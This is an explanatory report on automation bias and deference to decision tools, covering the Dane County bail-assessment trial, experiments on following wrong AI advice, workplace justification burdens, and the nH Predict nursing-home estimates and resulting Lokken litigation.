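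Judges set cash bail in 25.2% of cases without the printout and 25.6% with it, and Imai and colleagues concluded that the tool had little overall effect on decisions. Agreement with the tool still rose because cash bail became more common where the tool recommended it and less common where it did not, and these two shifts nearly cancelled out in the total. Imai and colleagues also saw signs, which they called only suggestive, that the printout made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-risk men. Greiner and colleagues found that the type and amount of bail varied clearly less from case to case when the judge had the printout, another effect that the totals don't show.

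It is harder to tell whether the influence improved decisions. If a judge sets cash bail, nobody can observe whether that person would have offended if released without it. Random assignment gets around this because both groups should contain the same share of people who would not have offended. If the printout leads the judge to give signature bonds to ten more such people, ten fewer of them face unnecessary bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues could therefore estimate the difference in error rates between the groups without knowing either rate. They found no significant improvement. Following the tool in every case would have been worse than having the judge decide without it, mainly because it would have imposed more unnecessary bail.

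The full trial, reported in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), confirmed the pattern. For example, among people with a new-crime score of 5, 45% received a signature bond when the printout was available and 58% when it was not, with bail of $500 or less accounting for most of the difference. New criminal activity followed in 28% of cases with the printout and 27% without, and there was no significant change in missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. The researchers' best guesses are that the tool sorted people poorly by risk in this county and that bail deterred hardly anyone. They estimate that bail would change the behavior of only about 5% of those arrested.

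Several features of the trial limit how far its results apply to other offices. Griffin and colleagues mention that the prosecuting and defence lawyers could also see the printout. A prosecutor who sees a score of 5 may ask for more bail, so part of the measured effect may have come from the lawyers' arguments. The analysis also assumes that the printout in one case did not affect decisions in the next. Imai and colleagues report evidence for this, but if judges slowly absorbed the tool's way of weighing a criminal record, decisions in both groups would have changed together and the comparison would not show it. Finally, caseworkers who see a score on every file may come to lean on it more than a judge who stays in practice by working without it in half of all cases.

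The county could not check for such a change later because it stopped keeping a comparison group. From 3 January 2020, staff printed the assessment for eligible defendants in custody generally, according to *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, a memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019). A tool's role may take years to change, so a single early measurement can miss it. Keeping a small comparison group permanently would take fairly little effort. An office that handles 10,000 claims a year could hide the score in one of every 20, which would give it 500 claims for the baseline. If baseline agreement were near 70%, the office could estimate the tool's effect on agreement each year with a standard error of about 2 percentage points, roughly as precise as the Dane County figure.

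### Traces in ordinary records

Most offices have never withheld a score from anyone, so investigators have to use whatever the records contain. Software often logs how long each case stays open, and these times are the basis for accusations that insurers' doctors approve refusals without reading the file. If checking a claim takes 45 minutes and the log shows 20 seconds, the caseworker did not check it, unless she had read the papers somewhere else. But the log doesn't show what she would have decided after checking. A long time is even weaker evidence, because a caseworker may leave a file open while she is at lunch.

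The written reasons for decisions can also be evidence of whether an aid is making them. If hundreds of letters repeat the program's phrase, such as "pattern consistent with undeclared income", caseworkers are probably not composing their own reasons. They may still be making their own decisions and using the phrase to save typing, and a standard letter would produce the same repetition. Even a mention of the tool can be ambiguous. PBS Wisconsin reported on a Dane County hearing at which the prosecution wanted $300 in cash bail and the defence wanted a signature bond. The official called it a close call, ordered the signature bond and said he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". The tool may have determined his choice, or it may have given him a respectable reason for what he was already inclined to do.

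Successful appeals are evidence of mistakes, because someone has looked at the case again, but they don't show how many of all the decisions were wrong. Suppose the benefits office suspends 1,000 payments, 50 claimants appeal and 40 win. Neither the 80% of appeals that succeeded nor the 4% of suspensions that were overturned is the error rate for all 1,000, because claimants chose whether to appeal. People with strong evidence or a good adviser are more likely to appeal, while someone who is ill or can't follow the letter may give up with an equally good case. A reversal also doesn't show that the score caused the mistake, since caseworkers made mistakes before they had a score. If the office had hidden the score from caseworkers in a random sample of claims, it could compare how often suspensions made with and without the score were overturned on appeal. Even then, the score might have changed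 which claimants lost their payments, and therefore who was able to appeal.

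## Why individual users defer to a tool's advice

A caseworker can hand her decisions over to a fraud score without choosing to. In the imaginary benefits office, she at first looks at the score when a claim puzzles her, and still opens the file. After some months, nearly all her checks have confirmed the score, so she starts checking only the scores that look odd. One busy winter she stops checking those too. By the following winter she is out of practice at reading bank statements. A check now takes her longer and is less likely to turn anything up, which gives her another reason not to start again.

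### When checking stops paying

Each of these steps can be reasonable, as a small model shows. Suppose the tool is wrong in a share *p* of cases. If the caseworker checks a case, she catches a wrong answer with probability *d*, and catching it avoids a loss *L*. The check costs her *c* in time and effort. Checking is worth her while as long as

p · d · L > c

Suppose an uncaught error does 50 times as much harm as the effort of a check, and a user catches 80% of the errors she looks for. If the tool's error rate is *p*, a check prevents 0.8 × 50 × *p*, or 40*p*, of harm on average, measured in units of that effort. Checking is therefore worthwhile only when the error rate is above 1/40, or 2.5%.

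Now suppose the vendor cuts the score's error rate from 4% to 2%. At 4%, a check saves 1.6 on average and costs 1, so she checks. At 2%, it saves 0.8, so she stops. The score now determines her decisions, although nobody has changed the contract or the user guide.

The more accurate tool also leads to more wrong decisions. In 1,000 claims, the old version makes 40 errors and she catches 32, so 8 claimants get a wrong decision. The new version makes 20 errors, but she has stopped checking, so 20 claimants get a wrong decision. By her own accounting she is still right to stop, because 1,000 checks would cost 1,000 and catch 16 errors worth 800 in total.

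Once a user stops checking a tool's advice, loss of skill makes the change hard to reverse. If a year without practice halves her chance of catching an error, from 80% to 40%, the error rate at which checking becomes worthwhile doubles from 2.5% to 5%. If a later update raises the tool's error rate back to 4%, she won't find checking worthwhile, although she did at that rate before.

*The Institutional Window* (2026) gives a formula for how much practice people need, which it credits to Singh and colleagues. To keep their skill constant, people must work a share *h* of cases themselves:

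h = γ / (φπ + γ)

Here π is the tool's failure rate, φ is the skill a person gains from dealing with a failure, and γ is the rate at which unused skill fades. If φ is ten times γ, people must work half of all cases when the tool fails 10% of the time, and 83% when it fails 2% of the time, because rarer failures give them less to learn from. The requirement is lower if people also learn from checking correct answers. If they learn half as much from checking a correct answer as from dealing with a failure, the paper's estimate for radiology drops from 92% to 67%. All these figures depend on assumptions about how fast people learn and forget.

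### What the model leaves out

A real caseworker doesn't know the tool's error rate and has to estimate it from the few errors she catches. If the true rate is 4%, checking is worthwhile, but she has a 52% chance of catching nothing in her first 20 checks. She could easily conclude that the score is almost perfect. Once she stops checking, she also stops collecting the evidence that might change her mind. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises a formal analysis by De Véricourt and Gurkan, which similarly found that people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are.

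An error also causes a larger loss for some people than for others. Suppose a wrongly stopped payment means a loss of 200 for the claimant but only 5 for the caseworker, who faces an awkward phone call. She has a personal reason to check the tool's advice only if the error rate is above 25%, while the claimant would want her to check whenever it is above about 0.6%. Her employer can widen or narrow that gap through what it rewards.

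The model also treats errors as evenly spread. Suppose the score makes 20 errors in 1,000 claims, and 18 of them are among the 100 claims from self-employed people. The error rate is 18% in that group and 0.2% in the rest. A caseworker who knows this will check the 100 files and skip the other 900. If she knew only the 2% average, she would have no reason to check any. For this reason, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon recommend tools that are predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, according to *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Knowledge at Wharton's summary of their research. They add that a company may rationally prefer a less reliable tool, because frequent errors keep its staff engaged.

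The model also leaves out psychological factors. It predicts that people will check a tool's advice whenever errors are common and checking takes little effort, but in experiments they often don't.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Psychologists who studied automation bias in simulated cockpits in the 1990s distinguished two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid gave no warning. In a commission error, the person follows the aid's wrong advice without checking it or despite other evidence.

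In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched a set of gauges and a map. Half had the aid, and the experimenters told them that it could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

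Of the 100 events that called for a response, the aid failed to announce six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid gave a wrong instruction at six other events, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

Even so, the aid improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events, and students without it to 84. Those who had the aid underestimated how reliable it was, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the instruments made more errors of both kinds. Similarly, a caseworker in the benefits office may know that the score is fallible and still feel that the software is now responsible for looking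 for fraud.

Checking the tool's advice in the simulator meant glancing away from a demanding task, but in a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), the evidence was the image the readers were already examining. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the design. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a finding is. With each image they saw a rating they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten of these ratings were correct, to establish the system's credibility. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

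| Readers' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

An error rate of 30% is far above any plausible threshold at which readers would start checking the tool's suggestions, and these readers had the image in front of them. The suggestion must therefore have affected how they judged what they saw. The percentages don't carry over to a clinic, because real products are wrong less often, no patient's treatment depended on the answers, and the tool began with an unusually good run of ten correct ratings. The order of the three groups is more likely to be the same in a clinic.

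*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study in which nine readers saw brain scans with and without AI markings, found an even steeper difference. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 when they read the same scans without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way. With so few readers, one expert unusually resistant to the AI's markings could account for much of that result.

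Training in AI use doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations offered to half the doctors. About 70% of participants chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

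Doctors who received only sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range from 8 to 20. This difference is averaged over all six cases, only three of which included flawed advice. If the flawed advice lowered scores only in those three cases, it lowered them by about 28 points. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether doctors do better with advice that is wrong half the time or with no advice.

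In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the question is how much the ball costs. Most people think of 10 cents first, but the answer is 5 cents. In the first experiment, 121 people worked without AI and 238 could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others.

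People consulted the chatbot in slightly more than half of the trials. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. The second figure overstates how often the chatbot led people into a mistake. People working alone got only 45.8% of the puzzles right, so many of those who followed a wrong answer would have made the same mistake without the chatbot.

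Accuracy is a better measure of how much wrong advice affected people. It was 71.0% when the chatbot had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 14 points compared with working alone. If it did no harm in trials where people didn't consult the chatbot, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points in the others, turning roughly one puzzle in four from right to wrong. That is a large effect, though much smaller than one would infer from the 79.8% figure. People with access to the chatbot were also more confident in their answers than those without it (77% against 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

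Shaw and Nave use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Across three experiments with 1,372 people, they classify as surrender 73.2% of the trials in which someone consulted a chatbot that gave a wrong answer. That figure includes trials in which the person would have given the same wrong answer alone. A 30-second time limit made people less accurate, but they followed wrong answers about as often with it (72.3%) as without it (74.6%).

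These experiments lasted an hour or two at most, so they show deference more clearly than the slow formation of a habit. Spatola (2024), in *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration*, came closer to testing the habit by comparing chatbots that gave people instructions, answers or both. In a later article, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), he writes that direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time. When the system gave incorrect guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to notice even obvious errors. This is the sequence in the benefits office, though Spatola's article doesn't give the size of the effect. Shaw and Nave cite research on the loss of skill by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in which doctors who had used AI during endoscopy did worse without it.

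### When people discount good advice

People also reject advice that would have helped them. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns about both this *algorithm aversion* and automation bias.

The best-known medical example is a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Fifty doctors worked through written cases using their usual reference sources, and some also had a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while the model working alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who didn't have it. Doctors with access to the model thus gained about 2 of the 16 available points.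 Some may have dismissed a good answer, and others may have asked poor questions and never seen one.

Evidence from ordinary clinical work is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a chatbot prepared some patients' cases before they saw a specialist. The researchers tested whether a classifier could tell from the doctors' notes which patients had used the chatbot. It did little better than guessing, and they found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. They consider this compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments. That is a little too strong, because the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly wrote what the doctors would have concluded anyway. Still, the specialists could question and examine their patients, and participants in most laboratory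 studies have no comparable source of information.

These findings are compatible with automation bias, because people who don't know when the tool is right can both reject good advice and accept bad advice. In the second experiment by Shaw and Nave, people without a time limit followed 80.3% of the chatbot's right answers and 74.6% of its wrong ones. Telling people who can't tell good advice from bad to trust the chatbot less would mostly replace one kind of error with the other.

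Experience seems to affect whether people err by following wrong advice or by rejecting good advice. The most experienced readers of scans were best at resisting the software's wrong advice, perhaps because they had firm views of their own to weigh against it. Those firm views could also make them reject good advice. Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

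The form of the advice may matter as much as the person receiving it. The radiologists in Dratsch's study saw a finished rating beside each image, and the doctors in Pakistan had a ready recommendation for each case. Goh's doctors had to put questions to the model and fit its replies into their reasoning, and they made little use of what it could do. The studies differ in many other respects, so this comparison is only suggestive. If it holds, caseworkers should defer more to a fraud score than to a chatbot they have to consult, because the score is already on the screen and takes the same form as the decision.

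The source of the advice also has some influence. Spatola reports that in his experiments on complex judgements, human expertise swayed people more than algorithmic expertise did. A caseworker may therefore defer to a tool's score more readily once a respected colleague has vouched for it.

### Remedies aimed at the user

Asking people to be careful has done little good. Skitka tested several reminders in a second simulator experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some were told that they *could* verify the aid's instructions and others that they *must*. Half also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction. Neither the order to verify, the prompt nor a partner significantly reduced errors. A third group learned about automation bias and how it leads to omission and commission errors. They followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after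 ordinary training. Explaining the bias prevented about a third of commission errors but had no effect on omissions, presumably because nothing prompts suspicion when the aid fails to announce an event.

A stricter approach is to make people form their own judgment before they see the advice, though they can still abandon that judgment for poor reasons. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes trainee radiologists who read mammograms, then saw an AI's assessment and could revise their own. When they changed a rating, they said about equally often that the AI had pointed out something they had missed and that they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. A trainee who becomes more confident in her reading because the AI agrees has learned nothing new from the image.

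Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, in *Five Degrees of Separation* (2025), compared several ways of ordering human and AI judgement in four medical tasks. In the traditional arrangement, doctors see the case and the advice together. In what the paper calls *inhibition*, they must record a decision before seeing the advice. In *displacement*, the first doctor never sees the advice. If the AI disagrees with her, a second doctor who has no contact with the first gives an opinion, and the majority decides. Displacement did best in three tasks, with 87% accuracy for MRI scans, 89% for X-rays and 85% for endoscopy. The traditional arrangement did best for electrocardiograms, at 82%.

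Displacement prevents the first doctor from deferring to the tool, because she hasn't seen its advice. But it takes a lot of staff time. In the two imaginary offices that shared a fraud score, staff working alone would have disagreed with the score on 100 of 1,000 claims on the coast and 400 of 1,000 in the city. Each of those claims would need a second opinion, and a caseworker in each office would first have to work through all 1,000 files unaided. Judging first also requires staff to work through every file unaided.

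Explanations are an easier remedy, but an unreliable one. Spatola cites a Stanford analysis which found that they reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when using the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to scrutinise the answer. In the checking model, a good explanation reduces the effort of a check. If the fraud program shows the one bank deposit that contradicts a claimant's declared income, the caseworker can look at it in a minute. If it lists 20 weighted factors, she would still have to open the file to verify them, so the explanation saves her no work.

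Tools can also warn people about particular cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors trained in AI six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and a numerical rating averaged from three language models of different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

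In the model, a traffic light replaces one average error rate with a rough estimate for each case, so doctors know which cases to check. The trial can't separate the effect of the light from that of the benchmark figure. Doctors may also start following the light without checking. If the three rating models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, a doctor will see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis and have less reason to question it than they would without the light.

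Shaw and Nave had more success with money and feedback. In their third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and were told immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for participants who had neither. They also accepted more of its right answers, 92.2% compared with 87.6%, so they were better at telling the two apart. They still followed more than half of the wrong answers. The experiment combined payment with feedback, so it doesn't show which one worked. A benefits office could seldom give feedback that quickly.

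As a tool improves, it becomes harder to keep people checking its output through pay alone. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, analyse a worker who chooses how much effort to put into checking an AI's output. If pay depends only on whether the final answers are correct, a lazy worker with an excellent tool earns nearly as much as a careful one. With a simple reward per correct answer, the least an employer must pay to keep people checking is inversely proportional to the tool's error rate, so cutting that rate from 4% to 1% quadruples the required payment. More elaborate pay schemes slow this growth, but the payment still rises without limit as errors become rarer.

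Their solution is for the employer to plant wrong answers in a small random share of the tool's tasks and pay a bonus to workers who correct them. The incentive to check then depends on how many errors the employer plants and how large the bonus is, rather than on how often the tool fails by itself. In the benefits office, the caseworker has no reason to check a score with a natural error rate of 1%. If test files with planted errors make up another 2% of her work, the error rate rises to about 3%, above her threshold of 2.5%, provided that she loses as much by missing a planted error as by missing a real one.

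The result is mathematical and assumes that workers know the error rates and weigh their pay against their effort. Workers must also be unable to recognise the planted cases. For these cases, Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the tool's past mistakes, which look natural but are limited in number, or altering correct answers, which is easy but may produce errors unlike the tool's own.

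## How targets, caseloads and the duty to justify disagreement turn advice into a rule

A caseworker can check a file, conclude that the fraud score is wrong, and still suspend the payment. Suppose that in the imaginary benefits office she opens the file behind a score of 85, finds payslips that the program missed, and becomes fairly sure that the claimant is honest. She can suspend the payment by pressing a button, but to let it continue she has to write a page of reasons, and if the claim later turns out to be false, her supervisor will remember who let it through. She follows the score to avoid the extra work and the risk of blame. This differs from automation bias because she did her own checking and believes the result.

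### Who has to give a reason

In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 people in the United States who regularly used AI systems at work. Each interview lasted about 90 minutes and took place at the participant's workplace, where the participant also demonstrated the system. The researchers compared who issued the decision, who could contest it and who had to explain it, and sorted the systems into three roles.

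Six doctors used an *assistant*, software that flagged something on a scan or suggested a diagnosis. They routinely judged its output and overrode it when necessary. Five people in banking worked with an *arbiter*, an underwriting system that approved or refused loans and left them to tell the customer. Two branch managers recalled customers who had gone bankrupt after a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. They thought the system had missed something important about these customers, but it gave them few ways to record what it had missed.

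The study calls the system that the other five worked with a *manager*. These five ranged from crew members at a chain to a marketing manager, and everyone expected them to follow the system's output. A recruiting director said that his team usually went with the AI's recommendation, and that anyone who disagreed had to explain why. Once the recommendation appears, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending".

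The same sign showed that the tool's role had changed in the benefits office, where by the second year a caseworker had to give a reason for letting a high score through. Lee and her colleagues use the term *accountability-authority asymmetry* for the resulting mismatch, in which workers remain answerable for outcomes that the system has partly or fully decided.

The interviews show that this arrangement exists and how it feels to work in it, but not how common it is. The finding about reasons rests on the five management interviews. Only two of those people used software that gave recommendations, while the others had systems that assigned shifts, stations or resources. The finding is also partly true by definition, because the researchers classed a recommending system as a manager only if workers had to justify departing from it. The interviews about each software role came mainly from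 one line of work, so the differences may reflect medicine, banking and management more than the software's role. The researchers interviewed only workers, and employers might have given different reasons for the same rules.

One crew member's account suggests that such a rule can be fragile. After someone visited to check whether they were following the scheduling system, the staff followed it for a while, then went back to doing what they liked. They had complied only because someone was checking, and they had lost no skill, so they could return to their old ways more quickly than a caseworker who has forgotten how to read bank statements.

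### How sure a worker has to be

A simple model shows how much the burden of disagreeing matters. Let *q* be the caseworker's estimate of the chance that the score is wrong. She can expect blame b_f if she follows a wrong score and b_d if she departs from a right one. Departing also takes effort *e*, because she has to write down her reasons whether or not she is right.

Following the score therefore costs her q · b_f on average, and departing from it costs (1 − q) · b_d + e. Departing is the cheaper choice only if

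q > (b_d + e) / (b_f + b_d)

If the blame is equal either way and justifying disagreement takes no effort, the threshold is 50%, and she does what she thinks is more likely to be right.

Now suppose her supervisor assigns 10 units of blame to either mistake, and writing the reasons for a departure is as unwelcome to her as 1 unit of blame. The supervisor reads every departure, so usually finds the wrong ones. But nobody reviews a suspended payment unless the claimant appeals, and suppose only one in five wronged claimants does. Following a wrong score then brings her 2 units of blame on average. The bar for departing from the score rises to 11/12, or about 92%, confidence that it is wrong, although nobody has told her to obey it.

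Suppose she thinks the score is probably wrong in 100 claims. She is 60% sure in 40 of them, 80% sure in another 40, and 95% sure in the last 20, and she is right as often as she expects to be. If she always followed her own judgement, she would make 25 mistakes. If she overrides the score only when she is at least 92% sure, she does so in just the last 20 claims and makes 57 mistakes. The log would record those 20 overrides but not the 80 claims in which she disagreed with the score and followed it anyway.

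If *e* is greater than b_f, the formula puts the bar above 100%, and she will follow the score even when she is certain it is wrong, however forgiving her supervisor is about wrong departures. A harmless-looking form can therefore end all disagreement in an office where staff never get into trouble for following a bad score.

Claimants need a much lower threshold than 92%. If wrongly stopping someone's rent money does five times as much harm as wrongly paying it for another month, the office should let the payment continue whenever the score has more than a one-in-six chance (about 17%) of being wrong.

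There are good reasons to ask people to justify departing from a tool's advice. Some workers are overconfident, and if a caseworker who feels 80% sure is right only 40% of the time, requiring stronger reasons prevents mistakes. Departures can also affect coworkers. In interviews by Lee and colleagues, a supply-chain analyst complained that people who ignored the system's output broke everything for everyone else. But a caseworker can also agree with a score for bad reasons, and neither argument explains why an office should leave agreement unexamined.

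### nH Predict and the 1% target

The best-documented dispute over whether an employer turned an estimate into a rule concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how long an older patient will need nursing home care after leaving hospital. Its owner, naviHealth, manages this care for insurers that sell Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the medical news site STAT investigated the program in 2023, and the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reproduces their articles.

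NaviHealth staff enter a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities. The program compares these details with a database of six million earlier patients, then estimates the length of stay and likely discharge date and outlines the help the patient will need. In one case the reporters observed, the program estimated a 17-day stay for a man in his eighties with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes.

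Care coordinators then follow the patient's progress. They are nurses or therapists, and STAT calls them case managers. Doctors called medical directors decide whether to refuse further payment. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), a court filing by naviHealth's parent company, says that a coordinator may approve a longer stay but may not deny one. If she can't determine that the care is necessary, she refers the case to a medical director.

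On paper, denial is harder than approval because it needs a second person and a doctor's signature. According to STAT, performance goals made denial easier in practice.

UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in 2020. According to internal documents obtained by STAT, naviHealth expected case managers in 2022 to keep stays within 3% of the days projected by its program, nH Predict, and lowered the goal to less than 1% for 2023. NaviHealth measured this across a whole caseload rather than patient by patient, so if the program projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, the 2023 goal allowed them just under 101.

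A 1% margin leaves very little room. The case manager whom the reporters observed had 27 patients. If each had an estimated stay of 17 days, the total would be 459 days, and the margin would be less than 5 days for all 27 together. A nursing-home association told a Senate inquiry about a patient who was predicted to stay 13.2 days but had a prescription for intravenous medicine that ran for another 16. Unless other patients left early, one such patient would use more than three times the entire margin.

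The target would be hard to meet even if the estimates were right on average. Suppose individual stays typically differ from them by about 8 days in either direction. The total for 27 patients would typically differ from the estimated total by about 42 days through chance alone, and a case manager who kept no patient longer than necessary would still miss the target 46% of the time. She can meet it reliably only by making the stays fit the estimates. NaviHealth's spokesperson said that the 1% came from company-wide data, where chance differences would largely even out, but the documents also listed it among an individual employee's goals.

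The 2023 goal counted "short stays", in which patients soon return to hospital or choose to recover at home. If a patient with an estimate of 17 days went back to hospital on the third day, the case manager would gain 14 days for the rest of her caseload, which would make the goal easier to meet.

Three former case managers told STAT that supervisors watched these figures closely. When a patient's appeal prolonged a stay, their managers asked what had gone wrong and what staff could have done to get the patient out on time. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for filing paperwork late. Another former case manager said the program had once helped staff anticipate a length of stay, but became something "you'd better make … happen or there's consequences".

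The company also trained its staff to demand reasons when nursing homes disagreed with the estimate. According to one training document, if a nurse argued that a patient was not safe to leave, case managers should reply that the estimate came from similar patients across the country and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" A spokesperson said the document was meant to draw evidence from nursing homes and did not set absolute rules. Even on that reading, nobody had to justify the estimate, and it stood unless somebody produced evidence against it.

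### Whether the doctors relied on the estimate

NaviHealth told STAT that the tool is "not used to make coverage determinations" and serves as a guide for families and carers. UnitedHealth said it does not use the tool to deny care or encourage employees to do so. It said medical directors make those decisions using Medicare's criteria, and that it assesses staff on many factors.

These statements are compatible with the existence of the target, which the company did not deny. The spokesperson said that if case managers missed it, naviHealth supervisors would look into the reasons, but would not apply it to an individual patient or judge an employee on it alone. The documents are good evidence that the target existed, but the evidence that it changed decisions comes from a handful of former employees, most of them anonymous and at least one dismissed. People who leave a company unhappily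 are more likely to talk to reporters. But these former employees also praised the program, which several called useful for understanding a patient's condition. They objected to how managers applied it.

In 2021, naviHealth staff in at least two states noticed that doctors reviewing cases were refusing longer stays for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, although the staff had clearly recorded this need. A supervisor replied that one reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager later told STAT that the company did not know of these complaints and that it trained reviewers to read all the documents.

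The other is the case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder who was covered by a different insurer, Security Health Plan. In 2019 nH Predict estimated that she would need 16.6 days of care. Two days before the insurer refused further payment, a naviHealth medical director cited the estimate while arguing that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. The insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, when she couldn't dress herself or push a walker without help. A federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative". The file shows that a doctor could see the estimate and use it as a reason to end coverage, but one file can't establish a general practice, and this happened before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth.

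The program's estimate may affect a doctor's decision even if the doctor never sees it, because it can influence when the stay is reviewed. UnitedHealth Group acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a stay should continue, though it says they choose the dates by their own clinical judgement. A stay can end only when somebody questions it, so if the program moves a patient's first serious review from day 30 to day 16, it has influenced the outcome without recommending a denial. STAT reported that the company told coordinators to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the exact date projected.

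There were sensible reasons for wanting shorter stays. For decades, nursing homes had earned more by keeping patients longer, and they sometimes billed Medicare for unnecessary care. Most people would rather be at home, where they are also less likely to catch an infection. UnitedHealth points out that Congress designed Medicare Advantage partly to control costs. If case managers tended to extend stays out of sympathy, a target could correct this.

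But an average is poorly suited to this use. Ruth Etzioni, a biostatistician, told STAT that the neediest people would suffer if insurers used it as a limit, because they take longer than average to recover. Ziad Obermeyer, who researches bias in algorithms, added that length of stay is not a biological quantity. Some earlier patients went home because they could no longer pay, and the program's training data included those stays. A case manager can allow for this if the estimate is only one of several things to consider, but under a 1% target, giving one patient more days means giving another fewer.

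### What the Lokken case has and hasn't decided

Gene Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare covered his rehabilitation for about 19 days, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. His family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died. His estate and another family sued in November 2023, and more patients joined later.

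In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), Lokken's estate and the other plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors, disciplined employees who departed from it, and knew that it had a "90% error rate". The 90% is the share of appealed denials that insurers or judges reversed, which is not an error rate for the program. The complaint also claims that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but its source is a study of a different market, plans bought under the Affordable Care Act. The complaint cites STAT for the target and the discipline, so it adds no independent evidence on either.

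Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two that survived allege breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents had told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the court can consider whether the company's use of the tool was consistent with those documents.

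UnitedHealth argues that only doctors refuse coverage and that they do so without relying on nH Predict. To test this, the plaintiffs asked for a wide range of internal papers. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on 9 March, granted much of what they wanted. The company has to hand over documents on:

- how nH Predict works, what its developers hoped to achieve, and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions
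- the savings it expected in nursing-home and similar care when it bought naviHealth
- the evaluation, pay and discipline of the staff who recommend on such care, back to November 2017
- the reviews of nH Predict by its internal AI Review Board

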